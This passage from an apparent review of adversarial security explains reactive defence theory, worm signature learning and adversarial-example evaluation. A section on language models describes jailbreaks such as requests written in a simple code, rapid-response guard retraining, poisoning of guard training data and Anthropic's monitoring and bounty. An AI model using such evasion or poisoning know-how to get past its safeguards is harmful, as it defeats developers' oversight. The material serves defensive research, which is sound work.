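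The other theorem concerns the return on attack. For any tolerance α, the cumulative return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + α times the return against the best fixed plan, provided that the graph has more than one edge and the game lasts long enough. A footnote gives a sufficient number of rounds:

T ≥ (13/√2 × (1 + 1/α) × W)² ln N,

where W is the total surface of the edges that leave the start vertex. In the example with ten edges, W is 10.

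The footnote is much more cautious than necessary. Every attack uses at least one edge that leaves the start, so a planner can always make attacks cost at least B/W = 10. If the reactive defender falls short of the best plan by r per round, the ratio of the returns is at most 10/(10 − r). For a tolerance of 0.1, r can be at most 0.91, and by the profit theorem, the shortfall is that small after about 15,000 rounds.

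| Tolerance α | Rounds by the footnote | Rounds from the profit theorem directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 590 |
| 0.5 | 175,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 million | 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 200 million | 1.2 million |

A website that suffers a thousand attacks a day would reach 15,000 in about two weeks, while a company that detects one intrusion a week would need almost 300 years.

Once the tolerance ε is small, both columns grow roughly with its inverse square, and a tolerance ten times as strict takes about 80 times as many rounds. Barth and colleagues say in their introduction that the game must last at least on the order of 1/ε rounds. That is true as a minimum, but their own lower bound shows that it is far too few rounds to guarantee the result.

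The results also hold for attacks that need several preconditions at once, such as a stolen password and access to a particular machine. Several uncoordinated attackers can be treated as a single attacker who chooses at random.

### Why the method works

The attacker's profit is reward minus cost. Because the comparison uses the same attacks against both defenders, the rewards cancel and only the difference in costs remains. The reactive defender therefore never needs to know what the attacker wants.

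The rest of the proof turns the budget problem into a standard online learning problem, in which a learner repeatedly divides weight among several options and then sees each option's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Barth and colleagues use the multiplicative weights method, which multiplies each option's weight by β raised to the power of its loss. Here the options are the edges. An edge has a loss of 1 if the attacker did not use it and 1 − 1/w(e) if the attacker did, so the money that raised the attacker's cost has the smaller loss. This gives the same shares as the algorithm's own weights, because adding 1 to every loss multiplies every weight by the same factor.

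Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, bounded the regret of this method. The idea is to follow the sum of the weights:

1. The weights start at 1 each, so their sum is N.
2. In a round where the learner's average loss is ℓ, the sum shrinks to at most 1 − (1 − β)ℓ times its previous value. The learner can only lose a lot in a round if the sum falls a lot.
3. The sum can never fall below the weight of the best single option, which ends at β^L*, where L* is that option's total loss.

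Together these give a limit on the learner's total loss L:

L ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β).

As β approaches 1, the factor on L* approaches 1 but the term with ln N grows. With the best choice of β, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Since costs add up linearly, no division of the budget does better in hindsight than spending everything on the best single edge, so the limit covers every fixed plan.

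This argument assumes that the defender knows all the edges from the start. Such a defender would first spend B/N on each edge and then reduce the share of any edge that nobody attacked. The reactive defender spends nothing on an unknown edge, so the first attack on it is free. Attackers save at most B × m this way over the whole game, which the theorem averages over the T rounds.

The constants in the theorem are less certain than the rates. Barth and colleagues take their bound from a later paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, but the leading term in Freund and Schapire's 1996 version is twice as large. With that term, the bound in the worked example is about 25 per round instead of 14.

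The proof for hidden edges also has a gap. It relies on the reactive defender always spending at least as much on a previously attacked edge as a defender who knows all the edges. This can fail because the reactive algorithm's β changes over time, while the β of the algorithm it is compared with is fixed. In the example where one edge is attacked three times and the other once, the reactive algorithm gives the less attacked edge 30% of the budget, while an algorithm with β fixed for a game of 100 rounds gives it 44%. The rates probably still hold, since online learning theory has similar bounds for parameters that change over time, with somewhat larger constants.

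### The best that any reactive defender can do

Barth and colleagues also show that no reactive method can converge much faster. Their example has one target, two edges of surface 1 and a budget of 1. The attacker chooses an edge each round by flipping a fair coin. The defender must divide the budget before the flip, so an attack costs 1/2 on average however the defender divides it.

By chance, one edge will come up more often than the other, about 54 times in 100 rounds on average. A planner who happened to spend everything on that edge would make the attacker pay about 54, against 50 for the reactive defender. In 10,000 rounds the figures are about 5,040 and 5,000. A hundredfold increase in rounds shrinks the gap from 8% to 0.8%, which is why the required number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the tolerance.

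The winning planner in this example has information that nobody could have had in advance. A planner who split the budget equally would also impose a cost of exactly 50 on the attacker. The lower bound therefore shows that the best plan in hindsight is a demanding standard, and it gives no reason to expect an actual planner to do better than a defender who only reacts.

### Where reacting does better

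A planner has to guess what attackers want, and Barth and colleagues give cases where a wrong guess is costly.

In one example, eight edges of surface 1 each lead to a different target. Only one target has a reward, of 8, but the defender doesn't know which. A planner with budget B can only spend B/8 on each edge, which gives the attacker eight times the return that a fully informed planner would allow. The reactive defender loses the first round and then spends the whole budget on the edge that the attacker used. If the attacker keeps using that edge, the cumulative return after ten rounds is only 11% higher than against the informed planner.

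In another case, the planner knows the rewards but not whether the attacker cares about profit or return. The headquarters is worth 10 to an attacker and a satellite office is worth 1, both edges have a surface of 1, and the budget is 9. To limit profit, the planner spends all 9 on the headquarters, which leaves a profit of 1 at either place. But the satellite office then costs nothing to attack, so the return there is unlimited. To limit return, the planner would instead spend about 8.2 on the headquarters and 0.8 on the satellite office, which holds the return to 1.22 at both. The reactive defender uses the same algorithm whether the attacker cares about profit or return.

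Real attackers also overlook things. A software company that finds five equally severe flaws in its own product has no reason to prioritise any of them, but attackers may know about only one. Barth and colleagues also imagine an intruder who attacks the human resources department without realising that the sales database is lightly defended and more lucrative. A defender who plans ahead prepares for an attacker who would have noticed, while a reactive defender spends money where the attacks are. The phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied used simple tricks and were imperfect attackers of this kind.

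In these comparisons, the planner never revises the plan. A planner who learned from the first attack on the star-shaped network could move the money as quickly as a reactive defender, so the examples are an argument only against planning without revising.

### The benchmark is a plan that cannot change

The theorems compare a reactive defender only with fixed plans, so a defender can match the best fixed plan and still do badly. Suppose the budget is 1 and attackers use edge A for 100 rounds and then edge B for the next 100, each with a surface of 1. Any fixed plan that spends the whole budget makes them pay 100 in total. The algorithm makes them pay 99 in the first half, because only the first attack is free. When they switch to B, the algorithm keeps most of the budget on A because of the hundred earlier attacks there, and the attackers pay only about 8 in the second half.

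The total of 107 is higher than under any fixed plan, although the defender guarded an unused edge for most of the second half. A planner who moved the budget at the right moment would have made the attackers spend 200.

Barth and colleagues say, without giving details, that similar results hold against a planner who may revise the plan a fixed number of times. That extension needs an algorithm that gradually gives less weight to old attacks, since the one described here fails on the example. They advise security chiefs to discount past attacks exponentially, but the algorithm they analysed gives an attack in the first round the same weight as one in the last.

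### The attack always succeeds

In this model, defence makes attacks more expensive but doesn't reduce the attacker's rewards. Barth and colleagues defend this as a manager's view of security, in which a company can never close every hole and many small patches together raise the attacker's costs smoothly. They acknowledge that a single patch works differently, since it does nothing until it is finished and may then stop the attack altogether.

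The theorems therefore bound the attacker's costs, not the defender's losses. If intruders copy the customer database in 1,000 rounds, the company suffers 1,000 thefts whether each cost the intruders 10 or 9. The higher cost helps the company only if it makes some intruders stop, and the theorems take the series of attacks as given.

A small difference between the two defenders can determine whether attacks continue. Suppose an attacker could get a return of 1.05 elsewhere. A planner who holds the return on attacks to 1 would drive that attacker away, but a reactive defender who is within 10% of the planner might allow a return of 1.1, and the attacks would continue.

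### What the attacker would have done instead

Regret compares defenders on the attacks that happened, but attackers might have acted differently against a different defence. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when opponents adapt, because it corresponds to a strange situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes different ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in that case.

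Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with the loss the best fixed choice would have had if the opponent had reacted to that choice. They prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. The opponent can pick an action that the learner has some chance of playing first, then set the loss in every later round to 1 if the learner started with that action and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner does afterwards. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within each round. But a player who had started with a different action and stuck to it would have lost nothing, so policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

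An intruder can behave much like this opponent. Suppose the intruder finds the database unguarded in the first round, installs a hidden entrance and uses it for years. An analysis based on ordinary regret would count the same thefts against a planner who had guarded the database from the start, although guarding it would have prevented them.

Part of the guarantee still holds. The minimax plan minimizes the attacker's best possible profit, v. No attack earns more than v against that plan, so the attacks that actually happened would have earned at most v on average. By the profit theorem, they earned at most 14 more per round against the reactive defender in the worked example, for an average of at most v + 14. This bound doesn't depend on what the attacker would have done otherwise, because v limits every attack. Freund and Schapire draw the same conclusion for repeated games in general.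 It also applies to the return on attack, because if no single attack returns more than some amount, no series of attacks does.

In the example of the headquarters and the satellite office, v is 1 when the budget is 9. After 1,000 rounds the bound is about 0.18, so no attacker can average a profit of more than about 1.18 per round.

The guarantee does not account for attacks that a plan would have prevented. With a budget of 11, a planner can spend 10 on the headquarters and 1 on the satellite office, leaving no profit at either, so a rational attacker stays away. Against the reactive defender, the theorem limits the attacker's average profit after 1,000 rounds to 0.22, which is small but may still make 1,000 break-ins worthwhile.

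Arora and colleagues show that learners can do better against opponents whose behaviour depends only on the last m rounds. The learner divides the game into blocks longer than m rounds, keeps its choice fixed within each block, and updates on the block's average loss. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent behaves as if the learner had always made that choice. If ordinary regret over T rounds grows with the square root of T, policy regret then grows with T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, after a million rounds ordinary regret would be 1,000 and policy regret 10,000. The method would help against spammers who respond to this month's filter, but not against an intruder who has a permanent backdoor.

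### No catastrophe, and a budget that moves

Barth and colleagues state two conditions for relying on a reactive strategy. One is that no single attack is catastrophic. If one attack could end the business, the defender may never get to use what it learned. The first attack on each unknown edge costs the attacker nothing, so a company with ten unknown edges has to survive ten such attacks. An intruder who would gain 8 from a break-in would lose money if a planner had spent 10 on defending that edge, but would pay nothing to get past the reactive defender. Barth and colleagues cite theft of credit card numbers as a loss that a company regrets but survives.

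The free attacks also matter more when attackers can easily find new edges. The theorem averages the loss from these attacks over T rounds, and that average is small if the number of edges is fixed and T is large. If every tenth attack used a new edge, 10% of attacks would be free however long the game lasted.

The other condition is that the defender can move the budget without penalty. Barth and colleagues have in mind a security chief who reassigns staff from firewall rules to database access. However, Katz and Livshits (2016) point out in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms* that although attackers often abandon one method for a more lucrative one, defenders rarely remove the old protection, because it is often impossible to prove that it is no longer useful. Maintenance work, slowdowns and false alarms then accumulate. Similarly, if "v1agra"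 has disappeared from incoming mail, a spam filter's developers can't easily tell whether spammers have given up on it or would use it again as soon as the rule was deleted.

Moving the budget only once per block of rounds can reduce this cost. Arora and colleagues show that a penalty for switching is equivalent to an opponent who remembers the previous round, so their method covers it. For example, the defender could reassign staff once a month instead of after every attack, but would learn more slowly. This works if moving money is expensive but possible. The algorithm cannot run if the defender can never take money back from an old edge.

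Besides these two conditions, the theorems assume that the defender can see every attack, and they leave out the cost of the monitoring this takes. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) studies attackers who secretly take over a system or steal its cryptographic keys, so the defender may not know that anything has happened. An attack that nobody notices adds nothing to n(e). If intruders use one route that sets off alarms and another that doesn't, the algorithm moves the whole budget to the route with alarms and leaves the other undefended.

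## Where does reacting to observed attacks work, and where does it fail?

The theorem about reactive defence assumes that every attack succeeds and that defence only makes attacks more expensive. Other researchers have modelled defences that stop an attack outright and attackers who try to mislead a defender who learns. They disagree about when it makes sense to wait for an attack before defending, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much an attack harms the defender and how much the defender learns from it.

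### Letting the attacker find the weak point

The iterated weakest link is an economic model of security spending in which a defender facing several threats decides each round which ones to protect against. The attacker then uses the cheapest unprotected one. Only the attacker knows exactly what each attack would cost, so the defender learns from each attack where the weakest point was.

Suppose a company faces five threats, and a successful attack earns the attacker 10. The attacks cost the attacker 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, so only the first three are worth carrying out, but the company doesn't know which ones they are. Protecting against one threat costs the company 1 per round, and each successful attack costs it 5. Over ten rounds, the company's options cost as follows.

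| Company's strategy | Protection | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect against all five from the start | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait for each attack, then protect against it | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Know the right three and protect against them from the start | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Waiting is cheaper than protecting against all five threats from the start because the company never pays for two defences that nobody would have tested. Protecting against one random threat from the start and then reacting would cost about 42 on average, which is no better than waiting. If an attack costs the company more than about 8.7, protecting against all five threats becomes cheaper than waiting.

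The company waits only because it does not know which three threats to defend against. A test that identified them would be worth up to 9, the difference between the last two rows. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) includes this possibility in the model by treating security work before a product's release as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and raise the attacker's costs.

Card fraud in Britain followed a similar course. After chips began protecting payments in shops and withdrawals from cash machines, criminals kept cloning British cards and used the copies at foreign machines that lacked this protection. Fraud without a physical card, such as in online shopping, rose far above the banks' forecasts, and many banks then began to issue readers that check a customer's PIN for online payments.

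The model depends on a stable list of threats. If criminals invented a new cheap method each time the company closed an old one, the company that waits would lose 5 in every round.

### How many mistakes can an attacker force?

A worm is a malicious program that spreads by itself. Security systems can recognise one by its signature, a set of byte patterns that must all appear in a message. Signature generators learn these patterns by comparing attacks with normal traffic. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) reported that the first generators were highly successful against worms that did not adapt. Nobody had yet deployed such a system widely, so worm authors had no reason to evade one.

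Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, analyzed what happens when attackers hide the real patterns among decoys. If the real signature is "aaaa" and "bbbb", the worm's author can add "cccc" and "dddd" so that "cccc" looks as suspicious to the generator as "aaaa", and "dddd" as suspicious as "bbbb". This leaves four possible signatures. With n real patterns, each of which looks as suspicious as r − 1 decoys, there are rⁿ possible signatures.

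Venkataraman and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any predictable signature generator to make at least n log₂ r mistakes when the signature has n patterns, each hidden among r candidates. For example, one real pattern might be hidden among 64 candidates, and a message might contain half of them along with everything else the signature requires. If the generator calls the message malicious, the real pattern could be in the other half, which would make the message harmless. If it calls the message harmless, the real pattern could be in this half, which would mean a worm got through. Either answer can therefore be a mistake, and each mistake eliminates only half the candidates. Finding the pattern takes six mistakes, and finding five such patterns takes 30. The attacker does not have to change the pattern along the way, because one of the 64 candidates makes all the generator's answers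 wrong. A generator that makes random choices can still be forced to make half as many mistakes on average.

The numbers get much worse if the generator may make only one kind of mistake.

| Generator, with five patterns and 64 candidates for each | Mistakes an attacker can force |
|---|---|
| May make either kind of mistake | 30 |
| May never flag harmless traffic | 315 |
| May never miss a worm | 1,073,741,823 |

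A generator that must never flag harmless traffic has to start by flagging only messages that contain all 320 suspicious patterns. Each worm that leaves out one decoy gets through and rules out only that decoy. A generator that must never miss a worm has to block anything that matches any of the 64⁵ candidate signatures, and a harmless message can rule out as few as one of them. Operators usually care a lot about not blocking legitimate traffic, so the middle row is closest to practice.

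The proof assumes that the attacker knows which algorithm and features the generator uses. The other assumptions favour the generator, which gets a correct label after every mistake, can update immediately, and faces a worm whose real signature never changes. Venkataraman and colleagues note that otherwise the generator might never find the right signature.

This limit is compatible with the theorem of Barth and colleagues. The 30 mistakes are the logarithm of the number of candidate signatures, and the reactive defender's regret also depends on a logarithm, that of the number of edges. In both models, the average loss from learning shrinks as the game goes on. But a worm may do all its damage early. If the generator needs an hour for each update, 30 mistakes let some version of the worm spread unhindered for 30 hours. *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*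 (2019) models this situation, with an attacker who wants to infect a certain number of machines and a defender who learns partly from decoy machines.

The attacker's advantage is smaller when attacks look unlike normal traffic. If at most half of the signature's patterns ever appear together in normal messages, and the generator only has to classify worms and regularly occurring traffic correctly, the lower bound for classifiers that add up weights falls from 30 mistakes to 6. A lower bound doesn't guarantee that any generator will make as few as six mistakes, and Venkataraman and colleagues say only that learning may work for such attacks.

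### Learning to defend against unknown attackers

Unlike a signature generator learning to recognise one worm, a police force or coast guard faces many attackers who want different things. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) studied a defender who has too few patrols to guard every target, so guards each with some probability. Each attacker observes these probabilities and chooses the target with the best expected payoff. Agencies such as the US Coast Guard already used algorithms to calculate the best probabilities, but these algorithms require knowing what the attacker wants. The defender in this study knows only that each attacker belongs to one of k known types, not which type will come next.

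They compare the defender with the best fixed plan, taking into account how the same attackers would have responded to that plan. Their guarantee therefore credits a plan for the attacks it would have diverted, which the guarantee of Barth and colleagues does not do.

If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, the defender's regret over T rounds with n targets and k attacker types grows no faster than √(T n² k log nk), apart from a constant. If the defender sees only which target was attacked, the bound is T^(2/3) nk log^(1/3) nk. With ten targets, three types and a million attacks, and ignoring the constants, these bounds are about 0.03 and 0.45 per attack, where payoffs run from −1 to 1. The second is almost a quarter of the whole scale, so it would mean little to a patrol service. However, it only requires the defender to be able to check one chosen target at a time,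 which is practical for rangers looking for poachers, who cannot watch a whole park.

Balcan and colleagues prove that without a list of attacker types, the defender can lose at least T/2 more over T attacks than the best fixed plan would, even when it learns who each attacker was after the attack. In their example, one guard watches the left target with probability p and the right target otherwise. The defender loses 1 if either of these is attacked, and nothing if a third target in the middle is attacked. Each attacker chooses the middle target when p lies within a certain range, the left when p is lower, and the right when p is higher. The first attacker's range is the upper or lower half of the possible values, and each later attacker's range is one half of the previous range, picked by a coin flip. Half the time, the defender guesses the wrong half and loses 1. But some value of p lies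 in every range, and a defender who had used it from the start would have lost nothing.

Barth and colleagues needed no list of attackers because their guarantee would not count the benefit that the winning plan in this example gets from steering attackers to the middle.

Balcan and colleagues assume that each attacker does what is best for them at the time. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider an attacker who keeps coming back and may accept a worse result now to mislead the defender's algorithm. For example, an intruder might repeatedly break into an unimportant department so that the security chief moves staff there from the payroll system. Their framework turns this into the problem of learning robustly from short-sighted opponents.

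### Updating a language model's safeguards

Developers of large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, train them to refuse harmful requests. People try to get around this training with jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get the model to comply anyway. Developers often put a classifier called a guard in front of the model to block these requests, so the contest between developers and jailbreakers resembles the one between spam filter developers and spammers.

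Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, noted that people had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of their release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block a whole class of them from a few examples. To test the idea, they took six known jailbreak strategies and prepared an altered version of each. One strategy, for example, wrote the request in a simple code, and its altered version used a different code. The defender then went through three steps:

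1. The defender observed one or more successful jailbreaks from each strategy, but none from the altered versions.
2. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The defender used the imitations and ordinary user messages to update the safeguards.

Retraining the guard worked best of the five ways of updating tested. After the defender had seen one example of each attack strategy, retraining cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for those strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions of them, averaged over three language models.

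The imitations accounted for much of the retrained guard's success. Without them, it let through 12% of all attacks, seen and altered together, compared with 1.3% with the full set. In another method, a language model wrote text patterns for filtering out attacks, much as SpamAssassin's developers wrote rules. This method was also very effective against the strategies it had seen, but it lost much more of its effectiveness against altered ones.

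The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues suspect this is partly because retraining adapted it to the collection of user messages they also used to measure refusals. A bigger limitation is that they chose the altered strategies in advance, and nobody attacked the updated guard knowing how it had changed. They acknowledge that attackers with that knowledge might find new strategies that exploit the method.

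Later work supports the need to keep updating. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses ten months of dated messages from real users and finds that detectors trained on earlier data do poorly on newer jailbreaks. In tests for *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an existing guard blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind. AdaptiveGuard treats unfamiliar inputs as possible attacks and learns from them. It blocked every test jailbreak after a median of two updates, half as many as the existing guard needed with the same training procedure. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) stores each jailbreak it detects, pairs it with a refusal, and retrains the language model itself on these pairs while the model is in use.

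*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that learned more slowly. It started with no knowledge of jailbreaks and detected 3.3% of them. After an average of about 90 hostile messages, it detected 80%. The experiments use different attacks and measures, so we can't tell from them which system is best.

### Seeing the attack and fixing it in time

Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it. In practice, developers must find the jailbreaks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how it does this for requests that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Guards block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and more powerful classifiers, too slow for live use, look for jailbreaks afterwards. Contractors watch public forums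 and black markets. A bug bounty pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works for most questions on a dangerous subject.

The bounty also tests the monitoring. Anthropic knows that participants are trying to get past the guards, so it can see how many of them its classifiers detect. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists this among its aims. Members of the public can also report universal jailbreaks through a form, according to Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). These channels help most if, as Peng and colleagues put it, most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use similar methods to those who don't, because a criminal with an unusual method has good reason not to report it.

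Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers to stop a new jailbreak within one to ten days, but that one exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix. It expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon. A fix within ten days would probably interrupt that work, but one that takes months might come after the attacker had learned enough. Anthropic is uncertain whether an amateur could get a useful plan out of the model quickly and carry it out alone.

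In a draft scale for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic rates jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. Assessors may raise it if no fix is likely soon. As a proactive defence, Anthropic also made the model's guards stricter than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests but are more likely to stop a jailbreak that nobody has reported yet.

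### When attackers write the lessons

Retraining on recent attacks exposes a guard to poisoning, just as it does a spam filter. *Rapid Poison* reports that by poisoning 1% of the data in the method of Peng and colleagues, attackers could make a guard block harmless requests or let jailbreaks through. The proof about signature generators showed that attackers could force many mistakes even when every label was correct. A developer can check new examples before retraining, but this delays the update, and the jailbreak keeps working until the update is ready.

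### When the first success is too much

Even a defender who sees every attack, fixes it within a day and learns only from clean data still suffers the first one. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may not be enough if a single answer from a model can cause great harm. Rapid response works better if attackers need a long series of answers, or if they try out a jailbreak on minor requests, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against threats where a little guidance is enough, although it considers these less likely.

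## Why did so many simulated attacks prove too weak, and what rules followed?

Around 2017, most designers of defences for image classifiers tested them without an attacker who had studied the defence, as Peng and colleagues later did with their guard. The designers ran well-known attacks and, when these failed, concluded that the defence worked. But an attack can also fail because it is not adapted to the defence.

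Suppose the designer changes the toy spam filter to output 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail instead of a score. It still sorts every message as before. The designer tests it with an attack that measures how a slight change in each word feature affects the output, then changes the word with the largest effect. For "viagra, free, click", a slight change might lower the hidden score from 3.0 to 2.98, but the output stays at 1, so every measured effect is zero and the attack stops without changing anything. The measured curve therefore stays at 0.8 whatever the budget, while the true curve still falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0, because a spammer can still get through by misspelling "viagra" and "free".

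Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence removes the information that the attack uses to find weaknesses but leaves the weaknesses in place.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures because it had proved so hard to make neural networks classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, which was enough to show that six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed. One detector caught 99% of the pictures made by two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered pictures.

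They then attacked each detector with full knowledge of how it worked, and evaded all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits.

Some detectors had learned to recognise traces of particular attacks instead of anything common to all altered pictures. The border of an MNIST picture is almost always blank, and the usual attacks changed it slightly. One detector relied on this difference without its designers realising it. An attacker could avoid changing those pixels, and the difference disappeared on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have no blank borders.

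Carlini and Wagner's own attack failed at first on another detector. The detector ran each picture through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network, and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner combined the network and the detector into a single formula and attacked that, but the detector still caught 60% of their pictures. They worked out that the formula's values varied too widely for the attack to balance fooling the system against keeping the change small. They then searched for pictures that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them, and Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only defence they had not completely broken. A designer who stopped after the first attempt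 could have reported in good faith that the detector resisted an attacker with full knowledge.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, measured how common gradient masking was. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which arose in three ways:

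- **Shattered gradients.** A step in the calculation is not smooth, or a rounding problem distorts it, so the gradient is missing or wrong. The toy filter that outputs only 0 or 1 is an example. The attacker can run the real defence to get its answer but use a smooth substitute to calculate the gradient, such as the toy filter's hidden score.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the picture or the network at random, so a gradient calculated once may point the wrong way. The attacker can average many of them.
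- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence passes the picture through a very long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can often restate the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. The table shows four of the six. The defences used different pictures and budgets, so the rows can't be compared.

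| What the defence does | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones | steps that are not smooth | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilds the picture from patches of unaltered pictures | random choices and steps that are not smooth | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the picture at random | random choices | 33% | 0% |
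| Moves the picture towards more typical ones | a long chain of calculations | 46% | 9% |

The resizing defence's designers dismissed a stronger attack, which would cover more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Averaging over only a sample of those choices made the attack possible.

Adding a masking defence to a sound one can weaken it. The pixel encoding combined with adversarial training was reported to achieve 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The attack used in training had been too weak, so the network had learned to resist only weak attacks.

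The other two defences both used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up. One kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the other kept 15%, close to what its designers had reported. Both teams had tested their own defences with strong attacks.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Designers responded to these results by testing more defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke them all. Most were no more robust than an ordinary network. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail in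 general, but they did not drop any after seeing the results.

One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Its stated purpose was to make gradients useless, and combined with adversarial training it was supposed to keep 50% accuracy under attack. A tiny change to the picture altered which values were kept, so each gradient was valid only in a tiny region. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the picture at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

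A second team tested its own defence with an adaptive attack that had the wrong aim. The defence was a detector that added noise to a picture and rejected it if the network's scores shifted suspiciously. It caught 71% of attacks in the team's tests. The team's attack allowed for the noise but still made the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer, and that unusual confidence set off the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed attacks that produced scores like those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the detector caught none of these attacks.

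The new attacks were always simpler than the ones the designers had used, and relied only on published techniques. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Reading a curve for a broken attack

Another of the thirteen defences shows how a security evaluation curve can reveal a faulty test. The defence combined several networks, and its designers reported 57% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also plotted accuracy against larger changes and took the falling curve as evidence that they had not masked the gradient. But accuracy was still nearly 40% when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Changes of that size can turn any picture solid grey, so an effective attack should have cut accuracy to about 10%, the rate expected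 from guessing among ten classes.

The fault was that the program calculated its answer by applying several functions in a row that nearly cancelled out but made the gradient unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps, which cut accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%, and a few refinements brought it below 5%.

The toy filter that outputs only 0 or 1 has a flat curve, which is the same warning sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends the two checks on the curve's shape, which come first in the table below, and several others. Most of the others compare two results that must come out in a certain order if the attack works.

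| What should happen | Likely error if it does not |
|---|---|
| A larger budget gives more successes | The search goes astray or stops at a dead end |
| An unlimited budget gives 100% success | Something prevents the attack from working, such as a masked gradient |
| An attack with many steps does better than one with a single step | The steps are too large, or the search gets stuck |
| An attacker with full knowledge does at least as well as one who can only send queries | The defence masks the gradient |
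| Random changes find no weakness that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack is failing |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | If it helps, the attack had stopped too early |
| The attack succeeds if the designer fixes the defence's random choices | The attack is faulty, whatever the randomness adds |
| The attack succeeds on the same network without the defence | Some other part of the system is blocking the attack |

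The pixel encoding's designers could have noticed their mistake from the fourth row of the table. Their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but images made to fool a different network reduced it to 67%, even though that attack used less information about the classifier.

Random search is a useful check on stronger attacks because it is so weak. If one altered picture in a billion fools a classifier, a million random tries have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attack that follows gradients should do far better, so it needs fixing if random search finds an altered picture that it missed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends comparing attacks picture by picture, because an average can hide the pictures on which the weaker attack did better.

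These checks cannot show whether the attack has the right aim. An attack that converges, uses every budget properly and beats random search may still be aiming for something that sets off the detector. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the tests of the detector that added noise. The remaining rule is therefore to attack the defence itself, which means including every part of it in the attack, asking why existing attacks fail, and changing the attack's aim accordingly. Carlini and his co-authors call their list of checks neither necessary nor sufficient. Some useless defences probably pass every check, and one of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not pass them all.

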